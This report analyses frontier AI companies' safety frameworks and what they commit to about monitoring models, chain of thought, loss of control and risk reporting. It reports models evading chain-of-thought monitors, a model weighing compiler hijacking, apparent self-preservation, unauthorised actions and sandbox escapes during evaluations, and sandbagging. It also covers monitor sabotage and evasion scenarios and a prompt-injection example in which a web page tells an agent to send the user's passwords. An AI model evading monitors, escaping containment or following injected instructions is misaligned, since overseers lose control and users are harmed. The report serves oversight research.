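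This shows only that the information is present, but a monitor must also be able to understand it. The team built an automated rater to measure how legible a model's reasoning is by default. It also developed a way to analyse when a developer can train a model on its chain of thought without making the text much harder to read. Some new model designs could do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it as text, so the team proposed a measure called opaque serial depth to estimate how far the necessity argument still applies to new designs.

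None of the three versions of Google's framework forbids training that rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, a practice OpenAI recommends against. The framework also doesn't require Google, in any version, to keep its models' reasoning readable. Google could therefore adopt a design with hidden reasoning without breaking a specific rule, though it would still have to assess the resulting risk if the model reached the stealth threshold.

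### What the tests have found

Google DeepMind's researchers first tried to show that current models lacked the abilities that would make monitoring necessary. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* presents five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of whether it can reason about itself, its environment and its deployment. According to the paper, a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. None of the frontier models in the study showed concerning levels of stealth or situational awareness.

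Google DeepMind used these tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro's instrumental reasoning, and it also examined the legibility of the model's chain of thought, as Shah and Farquhar explain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025, while version 3.0 of the framework was in force. The report describes four risk domains where severe risk may be most likely to arise and, separately, an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. The company was therefore testing for a danger for which its framework required no response.

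By October 2026 the assessment had become much broader. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the Critical and Tracked levels for loss of control. It adds a general assessment of loss-of-control risk and an alignment assessment covering cheating and overreach. It also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work "are getting automated". This suggests that Argon had not reached the Critical level for accelerating AI research. If so, the stealth threshold was the part of the merged domain most likely to determine how Google used the model.

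Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when motivated to, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Evading monitoring makes it worse at hard tasks, which fits the necessity argument and is reassuring about complicated plots. This is less reassuring about harmful acts that take little thought, such as deleting a log file, because a model might carry those out without revealing anything in its reasoning. Under version 2.0 of the framework, frequent evasion would have raised the question of whether the model was approaching Level 2. The current framework has no such threshold.

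thezvi also reports that Argon recognises much more often when it is being tested, with mixed evidence about how this affects its behaviour. In one passage of reasoning, Argon considers hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, and decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A monitor that saw only the model's actions would have recorded good behaviour. The reasoning suggests that the model behaved well at least partly because it was worried about being exposed, which is a weaker reason for trust. One passage can't show how common this is.

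Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Shah and Farquhar describe Gemini evaluations in which models behaved worse when they recognised the test, because they interpreted it as a measure of their strategic ability. In another case, ambiguous instructions caused what looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind therefore investigates whether suspicious behaviour reflects harmful intent, which is easier when the model's reasoning is readable.

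### What Google monitors and what it discloses

Google DeepMind (2026) said in June that it monitors the visible chain of thought of its AI agents. A month later, Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team had worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring systems into agents the company uses internally. They said they were still improving the monitors' quality, coverage and efficiency. When Google announced Argon, it said it was monitoring the model's chain of thought and actions so that it could stop the model when needed (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*).

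Google's practice therefore goes beyond its written commitment, as OpenAI's does. The framework requires monitoring only when a threshold is reached and Google finds the risk unacceptable, while the June statement describes monitoring as something Google already does. Google could scale that monitoring back without breaching the framework if it still judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The framework also does not require Google to publish how well the monitoring works. Google DeepMind says it constantly measures coverage, response time and the share of misaligned behaviour that its monitors catch. Shah and Farquhar give no figures for any of these and do not say which internal agents have monitors, so an outsider cannot tell from their account whether the monitors examine most of the agents' activity or only a small part. OpenAI's information about coverage is also incomplete, but OpenAI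 does name the groups of models and kinds of work that its system covers.

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a Critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The stealth threshold is only a Tracked level, so a model could reach it, and even learn to evade Google's monitors, without triggering this provision.

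## What does Anthropic promise about monitoring, and what does it report doing?

Anthropic promises to publish an account of how it monitors its own models. Its stronger promise, to log its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs, applies only once its models can automate AI research. Versions 2.2 (May 2025) and 3.4 (July 2026) of its Responsible Scaling Policy both discuss monitoring, but neither mentions chain of thought.

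The phrase does appear, in a different sense, on the web page where Anthropic records the policy's history. Anthropic reported there in October 2024 that some of its capability tests had omitted "chain-of-thought prompting", which means asking a model to write out its steps so that it performs better. In version 3.4, "reasoning" refers only to Anthropic's own arguments about risk.

### Version 2.2: monitoring for misuse and theft

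Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Once a model needed the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. One of the seven criteria for showing this was monitoring, which required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then to review the system's performance regularly. The policy's examples included studying past conversations and "any necessary retention of logs".

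Specifying the evidence in advance is useful because a company that sets its standard after looking at the logs can nearly always find one it meets. But Anthropic chose the evidence itself, and the policy set no minimum detection rate.

Version 2.2 also used the word "monitoring" for other things. In the security standard, it meant watching for intruders who might steal a model's weights. In training, it meant tracking a model's abilities so that Anthropic could pause if, before ASL-3 security was ready, the model became as capable as one that needed it. The deployment standards also covered Anthropic's employees, whom they treated as possible misusers of a model. For employee use, the company required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive testing it required for general release. The policy gave the risk that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals as an example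 of a future risk to which the framework might respond.

The clause closest to a promise to monitor for misalignment applied to models that reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning they could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would describe mitigations "such as monitoring and other safeguards", so Anthropic had to reduce the risks but could do so without monitoring.

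In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

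### What Anthropic plans alone and what it recommends to everyone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out its thresholds in a table that lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. A footnote says the plans column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Some of these are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most with target dates, which the policy requires Anthropic to maintain. The policy says these goals "are not hard commitments". Anthropic (2026) last revised them on 19 October.

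| Document and clause | Wording | Whom it would catch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, misuse | "any necessary retention of logs" | Users seeking dangerous help | Example of how to meet a requirement |
| Version 2.2, security | "ongoing and effective monitoring" | Thieves and intruders | Part of a required security standard |
| Version 2.2, AI R&D-4 | "monitoring and other safeguards" | Misaligned models | Example within a required safety argument |
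| Version 3.4, sabotage, own plan | "our monitoring practices" | Misaligned models | Promise to describe them |
| Version 3.4, sabotage, industry | "Monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally" | Misaligned models | Recommendation |
| Version 3.4, automated research, own plan | "maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities" | Attackers, employees and misaligned models | Plan for that threshold |
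| Version 3.4, automated research, industry | "controls and/or monitoring" | Employees, including the chief executive | Recommendation |
| Roadmap, October 2026 | "use AI to analyze these records" | Attackers, employees and misaligned models | Goal for 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic recommends more than it promises. At the sabotage threshold, it says any frontier developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument may rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add some combination of restricted access, code review, evidence about the models' tendencies, and monitoring. Under the wording "and/or restricting," a developer could still limit what a model can do instead of monitoring it.

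Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but says it cannot guarantee that it will, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Another clause could oblige Anthropic to improve its monitoring if a competitor does so first. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could match that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". OpenAI's expanded monitoring of training and evaluations might qualify, but Anthropic would decide whether it did. The clause does not require Anthropic to delay a model while it catches up.

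### A duty to describe monitoring

Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, such as agents trusted with much of an AI company's own work. Anthropic promises that once its systems reach this threshold, its Risk Reports will detail its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk.

This differs from a duty to monitor. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what it has described "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Suppose Anthropic states in a Risk Report that automated monitors examine half of all internal agent sessions, then cuts the share to a tenth to save computing power. The cut would break a promise to examine half, but version 3.4 allows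 it if Anthropic reports the change and makes that attempt.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic made the cut the day after one report's coverage date, the public might not learn of it until the next report, about seven months later.

A Risk Report must list the safeguards in place for each model it covers and discuss how effective they are. When Anthropic describes its "monitoring practices", the policy does not require it to state what share of activity it monitors, what share of misbehaviour its monitors catch or whether those monitors read a model's reasoning.

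The reports must cover all public models, but only those internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic always includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But a research model that runs only in tests, as OpenAI's IM1 did in the Hugging Face incident, might not be covered.

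Employees can check more than the public can. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with nearly all staff, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could confirm that Anthropic had published a description of its monitoring without judging whether the monitoring worked.

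The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report's substance only when the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and its redactions prevent a public reader from judging Anthropic's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. In the policy's summary table, Anthropic promises outside review at that threshold without mentioning redactions, but the column's footnote means the narrower rule probably applies.

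### "Eyes on everything"

At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic says it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It would gather the logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The AI would also look for training processes or data that conflict with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

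This clause comes closer than any other in the policy to a duty to monitor models for misalignment. It does not specify whether the logs include an agent's written reasoning or only its commands and code changes, which would not show why the agent made them. The policy also does not specify which development activities are "critical", or whether evaluations are among them.

The Roadmap describes the same plan more cautiously, as "moving toward" that state, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The edition that Anthropic (2026) published in May has the same wording and date.

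Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have the logging in place by then. But Techkoll reported in mid-November that Anthropic had already activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic reached it at least six weeks before the deadline for the associated logging. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to finish the logging system before continuing to develop or internally use a model that reaches the threshold.

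At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps these models from most customers but does not by itself stop Anthropic's staff and systems from using them, so internal monitoring matters more while it lasts.

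While developing a way to verify that an output came from a particular set of model weights, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to everything its models write internally. Anthropic says the system has caught one rare and harmless error. The signatures could reveal that an attacker had secretly swapped or altered a model, but they would not reveal a misaligned model, because its outputs would come from the correct weights and carry valid signatures.

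### What the August 2026 Risk Report argues

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a detailed appendix on monitoring internal use. The main text argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Monitoring and other safeguards become important if one of these judgements is wrong.

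In the report, Anthropic considers those safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe arising from internal use if a model's misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. One possible reason is that when one Claude model monitors another, a fault they share could affect the monitor too.

According to the report, a misaligned model is less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use it than when Anthropic does. This is a reason to prioritize internal monitoring over monitoring customers' agents.

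The appendix separates asynchronous monitoring, which examines past activity, from measures that can block an action. Anthropic's main asynchronous system is automated, and the company has tested how well it works. The blocking measures include sandboxes, model weight security, and reviews of proposed code changes. In internal deployments, Anthropic also uses classifiers that can block actions.

An asynchronous monitor has time to consider more context, so it may recognise a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless, but only after the agent has acted. Engineers can then remove a flaw that the agent inserted into a program, but they cannot get back secret files that it sent to an outside server. The report therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also treats separately the risk that a model deliberately underperforms across many tasks, for example by doing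 slightly worse safety research than it could, because no single action would reveal this.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The last possibility also limits what tests with staged misbehaviour can show about a monitor, because a model that recognises the test may not misbehave as it would in real work.

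The report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review might catch mistakes, but it adds little independent assurance that Claude can be trusted. Version 3.4 recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic says it reports the results of an automated alignment assessment for every model it assesses, and that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Both help readers judge how likely a model is to misbehave, but they do not measure how much of the model's everyday work anyone monitors.

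### Unauthorised actions during evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also arose while the company was testing its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect that month, does not require the company to monitor evaluations as they run or to read a model's reasoning during them.

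The Risk Report published the following month discusses asynchronous monitoring in training and evaluations, and lists sandboxing as the blocking measure for those settings. The monitoring can reveal that a model has left its sandbox, but stopping the model depends mainly on the sandbox. OpenAI's July evaluation similarly relied on isolation, and the isolation failed. A live monitor that could pause a run would give Anthropic a second chance to intervene.

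Anthropic did not change its published goal for internal monitoring after the disclosure. The October Roadmap does not bring forward the "eyes on everything" date or say whether the logs will include evaluations. It adds security goals for data centres and computing platforms, which Anthropic attributes to the expansion of its own infrastructure.

The October page also repeats Anthropic's 22 February assessment that its alignment tests and monitoring are enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low (though not negligible)". Unauthorised actions in a test do not necessarily contradict this, since a model can break rules without being able to cause a catastrophe. But the assessment predates the disclosure by five months, so the August Risk Report is the better guide to Anthropic's view.

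### How the Roadmap's goals turned out

Anthropic keeps an archive of finished, revised and abandoned goals, so its plans can be compared with the results. Its clearest success concerned misuse. The company wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. It tested an automated system on eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human participants took weeks or months. Anthropic finished this work almost three months early.

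By 1 January 2027, Anthropic also aims to have a system that can investigate coordinated attacks across many users and conversations with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

Anthropic retired its alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", on 19 October, 18 days after its target date, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It had planned to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check at first, found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on another sample also flagged nothing.

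When a check finds no violations, the data may contain none or the check may have missed them. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by planting known violations in the sample and counting how many the process caught. The original goal covered only violations that Claude could detect, so the process was unlikely to find subtler ones. Anthropic also acknowledged testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

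Under the retired goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" approve a model for temporary internal use before its alignment audit is complete. Without the audit's results, Anthropic would rely more heavily on monitoring and access limits during that period.

As of October, the Roadmap had no dated goal specifically for alignment, although the logging plan covers AI insiders. In May, Anthropic decided not to set a new public goal on keeping customers' data, saying that its internal processes would provide enough pressure. A month later, it introduced the 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Anthropic can therefore make substantial changes without announcing a goal first, so the lack of a dated alignment goal does not prove that it had stopped improving its monitoring.

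### Why Anthropic replaced fixed commitments

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety framework in 2026, when it also dropped its original pause pledge, was that one company cannot control the risk that the whole industry creates. It also gave a technical reason, saying that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards the model would then need, and that it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". When it assessed Opus 4.6, for example, it struggled to decide whether the model had reached a threshold it had already defined.

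This is a reasonable concern for Anthropic's monitoring, as it is for OpenAI's, because newer models may evade a monitor that worked on older ones. A public goal with a deadline can still put pressure on the company. Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function" that helps it coordinate work across teams when safety conflicts with immediate commercial priorities. It also promises to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them.

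The policy's critics object that Anthropic had let people rely on its earlier promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique from April 2026, thezvi argues that breaking those promises made later cooperation harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments. He credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep the promises, but thinks people should still trust it less. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

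The earlier policy was less absolute than some of these critics suggest. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. But Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy.

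In the second part of the critique, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concludes that it depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. For misalignment, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to reduce the risk to an acceptable level once a model reached AI R&D-4, whereas version 3.4 requires it to describe the risk at the sabotage threshold. The older requirement was stricter as written, but it would not have applied to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had determined two weeks before rewriting the policy that the model had not reached AI R&D-4. Under the newer requirement, Anthropic has already published a report with an appendix on monitoring.

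GovAI takes a more favourable view. It considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency, and would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow. But it notes that these documents still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

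Critics can use the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations to hold it to account. thezvi points out that the recommendations describe what Anthropic believes the industry needs to do to stay safe, so if Anthropic does less, its safeguards are insufficient by its own reasoning. He cites the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford, who would see such a shortfall, at least while Anthropic is in the lead, as a sign that the company's experiment in governing itself has largely failed. The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. Outsiders can therefore check every new report for an explicit answer on sabotage and ask what monitoring evidence supports it.

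## What do Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other developers commit to?

Of the frameworks from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, only Meta's mentions checking a model's chain of thought, as a way to catch outsiders who hijack an AI agent. xAI's framework describes filters and monitoring for its released models. Microsoft's and Amazon's monitoring clauses cover only people who misuse their services or attack their systems.

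### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's first framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates it to 3 February 2025. Meta has since replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, which adds loss of control as a third area.

When Meta announced the change, it called the new version "more rigorous", and the test for which models need safeguards is indeed stricter. Meta now asks whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, whereas it used to ask mainly whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. The new test covers more models because a model could substantially contribute to an attack by giving attackers valuable help, even if they could get the same help from a rival's product.

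Meta's planned response to a dangerous model has changed less than its new, weaker-sounding labels suggest. For critical risk, Meta changed the required measure from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In the 2025 text, as METR quoted it, Meta promised to stop developing a critical model only if it could not mitigate the risk. Under the 2026 text, Meta can continue only once it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Both versions would require Meta to stop work on a model that it could not make safe enough, and both let Meta judge whether it has done so.

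### Loss of control as a failure of oversight

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems capable of significant real-world effects, and have no feasible way to regain that power. It focuses on two existing controls, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation. Meta argues that many routes to disaster involve such controls failing, and that it can measure whether a model is able to defeat them. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control, because it thinks many of them are unforeseeable.

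Testing could fail if AI development speeds up and new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them, or if a model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use. Monitoring could fail if a model sabotages the monitors by disabling or corrupting them, or evades them by adapting its behaviour so that they find nothing wrong. Meta treats sabotage and evasion separately. A model has to interfere with the monitoring software to sabotage a monitor, but it can evade one just by producing output that looks acceptable.

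These monitoring scenarios resemble the Level 2 threshold that Google removed from its framework ten days later. Meta therefore has a published point at which it must consider that its monitors may have stopped working, while Google no longer has one.

Meta assesses a model in two stages, starting with a "capability checkpoint" that uses fairly simple tasks. To see whether a model might defeat monitoring, testers give it a main task and a side task with competing objectives, then compare its performance on both with its performance on the main task alone. In an invented example, a model reconciles a set of invoices correctly in 90 of 100 trials. Testers then ask it to reconcile the invoices and also copy the supplier list to a folder where it does not belong. If it does both in 85 of 100 trials, it has largely preserved its performance and reaches the checkpoint. If it does both in only 30,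 it probably does not reach the checkpoint. Meta has not published how large a drop in performance would keep a model below the checkpoint.

Another checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete, without help, software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. That is a low threshold for a coding agent in 2026, so Meta should expect many of its models to reach the second stage.

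In the second stage, Meta tests whether the model can identify the monitoring system and evade it undetected, either by changing its outputs or by interfering with the monitor. A model also counts as having this ability if Meta cannot rule it out with reasonable confidence. If Meta concludes that the model could substantially contribute to one of its scenarios, it uses further analysis, including safety cases, to decide whether the risk is high or critical. A model that does not reach a checkpoint needs no monitoring or other specific safeguards against loss of control.

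Meta also considers how a model tends to behave. Its illustrative thresholds are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These thresholds are lenient for a model that has already shown it can pursue a second task alongside the one it was given, and Meta expects to revise them.

Containment is not one of the two controls that Meta measures. Meta lists a model escaping through security flaws, including during an evaluation, as an "emerging" scenario that needs more research before Meta can assess it rigorously. OpenAI's agents escaped in this way three months after Meta published the framework. An agent that broke out of its test environment without touching or deceiving a monitor might not fit either of the failures that Meta defines.

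### What Meta promises to monitor

Meta makes its firmest monitoring commitment on misuse, saying it will "monitor for malicious cyber usage and breaches in our mitigations across our products". For chemical and biological risks, it promises to keep checking after deployment whether its safeguards work.

As an example of what it would accept before deployment, Meta describes a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test with questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The minimum falls to 40% when testers add typical techniques for getting past the safeguards. A model could therefore pass even if 60% of those attacks succeeded, so Meta would need checks after release to find the people making them.

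The chain-of-thought clause appears in the cybersecurity section, in a passage on prompt injection attacks, where an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the user's saved passwords to a stranger. Meta says it uses a tool called LlamaFirewall to help detect such attacks through "input classifiers and chain-of-thought auditing". The classifiers might detect the hidden text. If they miss it, auditing might show that the agent's reasoning has moved from hotels to passwords.

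Meta's auditor monitors the model's reasoning for departures from the user's request caused by an attacker. It might also detect an agent that had abandoned its task without an attacker's influence, but Meta does not promise to use it for that. Meta mentions LlamaFirewall as an example of a current defence but does not commit to running it on every product or on models in training.

For misalignment, Meta says its near-term strategies "will focus on" several tasks, including expanding its systems for detecting behaviour related to its loss-of-control scenarios, both before and during deployment. It will also research and implement ways "to maintain effective model monitorability as capabilities advance". The clause does not specify which models Meta will monitor, how much of their activity it will cover, or whether the monitors will read the models' reasoning.

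Meta makes a more definite promise about disclosure. It publishes a preparedness report with each major release, and these reports will disclose known problems with its safety testing, including "evidence that the training process may cause obfuscation of a model's reasoning". If Meta penalised a model in training for writing down bad intentions and found that the model had learned to conceal them, it would have to tell the public, but it would not have to stop the training or withhold the model. The duty also depends on Meta looking for such evidence. Still, the promise gives outsiders a way to learn that a model has become harder to monitor, and it applies whether or not the model reaches a capability threshold.

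Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment. It promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and, "as appropriate", to send the authorities a summary based particularly on monitoring and evaluations. This implies that Meta monitors its internal models, or plans to, but it does not say what the monitoring examines. Meta also expects to need new systems, including some that analyse how its staff and services use these models.

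Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta's loss-of-control provisions and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments among the industry's constructive attempts at preventing an existential catastrophe. But its reviewers judged these attempts "entirely inadequate" and gave no company more than a C- in that area. They also questioned the industry's reliance on readable reasoning because "detection is not prevention". This objection applies fully to a monitor that only records what happened, but less to one that can prevent harm by pausing an agent early. Meta has not committed to automatic pauses for misaligned behaviour, so the criticism of its framework is fair on this point.

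### What Meta reports about Muse Spark

Meta published its first preparedness report, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, with the new framework. The report covers a reasoning model that powers the Meta AI assistant. An appendix on how Meta set up its evaluations has an entry for "Monitoring Prompts", the instructions given to a monitor, which suggests that Meta tested the model against a monitor.

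Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) covers the successor, which Meta also offers to outside developers. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the high-risk threshold in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. It therefore added safeguards against misuse, including a way to "aggregate and assess long-term patterns of user activity". This is clearly meant to catch misuse that filters on single requests miss. Meta gives few details so that attackers cannot plan around the system.

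Meta rated the model's risk of loss of control as moderate or lower because the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies needed for it. Meta's pre-release assessment includes a section on "Reliable Monitorability", which examines how well a monitor can follow the model. The report's summary of test results gives some idea of what changed between versions.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
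|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty under pressure (higher is safer) | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Misaligned behaviour by an agent (lower is safer) | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| Google DeepMind's stealth tests | Ability to get around oversight | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests | Ability to reason about itself and its setting | 29.3 | 55.1 |

The older model scored 47.7, just inside Meta's 50% limit for misaligned behaviour, and the newer one scored 1.1. But the newer model also did much better at reasoning about its own situation, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well because it is being tested. The scores do not show that this happened, but the possibility makes the drop harder to interpret. Meta's own framework treats awareness of evaluations as a way testing can fail.

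SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 6.8, compared with 7.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 for GPT-5.5. These low scores are reassuring about monitoring in this kind of test, but a real deployment might use a weaker monitor or none.

Outside developers can connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, and their products will differ in design and safeguards. Meta recommends that these developers add controls such as a strict list of permitted tools and an isolated workspace. Meta therefore leaves some of the monitoring of agents to its customers.

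### How xAI's tests for loss of control changed

xAI has published three versions in less than a year. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), of 20 August 2025, divided the danger into malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), of 30 December, kept that division and declared that the document complied with California's Senate Bill 53. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

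In the December version, xAI described loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify. It therefore measured tendencies that might make such scenarios more likely, naming dishonesty and sycophancy. It measured dishonesty with MASK, a test that asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. For example, a model might state correctly that a drug has a dangerous side effect, then deny it when told to act as the manufacturer's salesman. xAI measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery toward the user, with a method that Anthropic had introduced.

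Only dishonesty had a limit. xAI would deploy a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK. Meta's minimum score of 40% may be looser. If both companies count dishonest answers the same way, it would allow a model to be dishonest in up to 60% of its answers.

xAI seems to have exceeded its limit almost immediately. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, a week after publishing the August version. Its model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach. It argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

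The argument about capabilities is somewhat convincing, because a weak model can do less damage even if it lies. The argument about coding is much less convincing, because an agent that edits software and runs commands has more opportunity to cause harm than a chatbot. Its user also relies on it to report honestly what it has done. OpenAI and Anthropic focus much of their internal monitoring on such agents.

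The June 2026 version of xAI's framework names no benchmark for loss of control and sets no numerical limit. It also omits the earlier rule that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. xAI now says it uses "a set of benchmarks", including tests of behaviour, simulated deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after deployment. It will proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The framework refers to risk tiers but does not define them.

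Dropping the MASK limit removed little protection, since a 50% limit was weak and a model can be honest in a fixed test without being easy to control. A broader set of tests, including agents in simulated work, could be more informative. But anyone could compare the old limit with the figure in a model card, which is how the commentary on Grok Code Fast 1 found the apparent breach. The June version gives outsiders no number to compare with that figure.

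### Whether xAI reads its models' reasoning

xAI's June framework mentions reasoning traces once, in its security section. xAI protects them from "large-scale extraction and distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's written reasoning and uses it to train another model cheaply. The December version has nearly the same passage. xAI doesn't say in either version that it reads the traces to find out what its own models are doing.

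xAI's clauses on misuse cover requests and outputs. In December it described filters that monitor users' conversations for dangerous topics in biology and chemistry, and decline to answer when they find one. It also listed classifiers for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The current list of safeguards mentions classifiers only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, in a separate passage on cyberattacks, xAI says it secures its systems through "moderation filters and monitoring of production deployments".

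xAI cannot be classed as monitoring only misuse, because it also describes monitoring its models for bad tendencies. In December it said it observed its models' responses so that it could react quickly to untruthfulness or sycophancy. It pointed out that Grok answers people in public on the social network X, where anyone can notice and report a problem. The June version similarly lists monitoring of public comments on X as a way of learning about serious incidents, along with internal alerts, tests and reports from staff and users.

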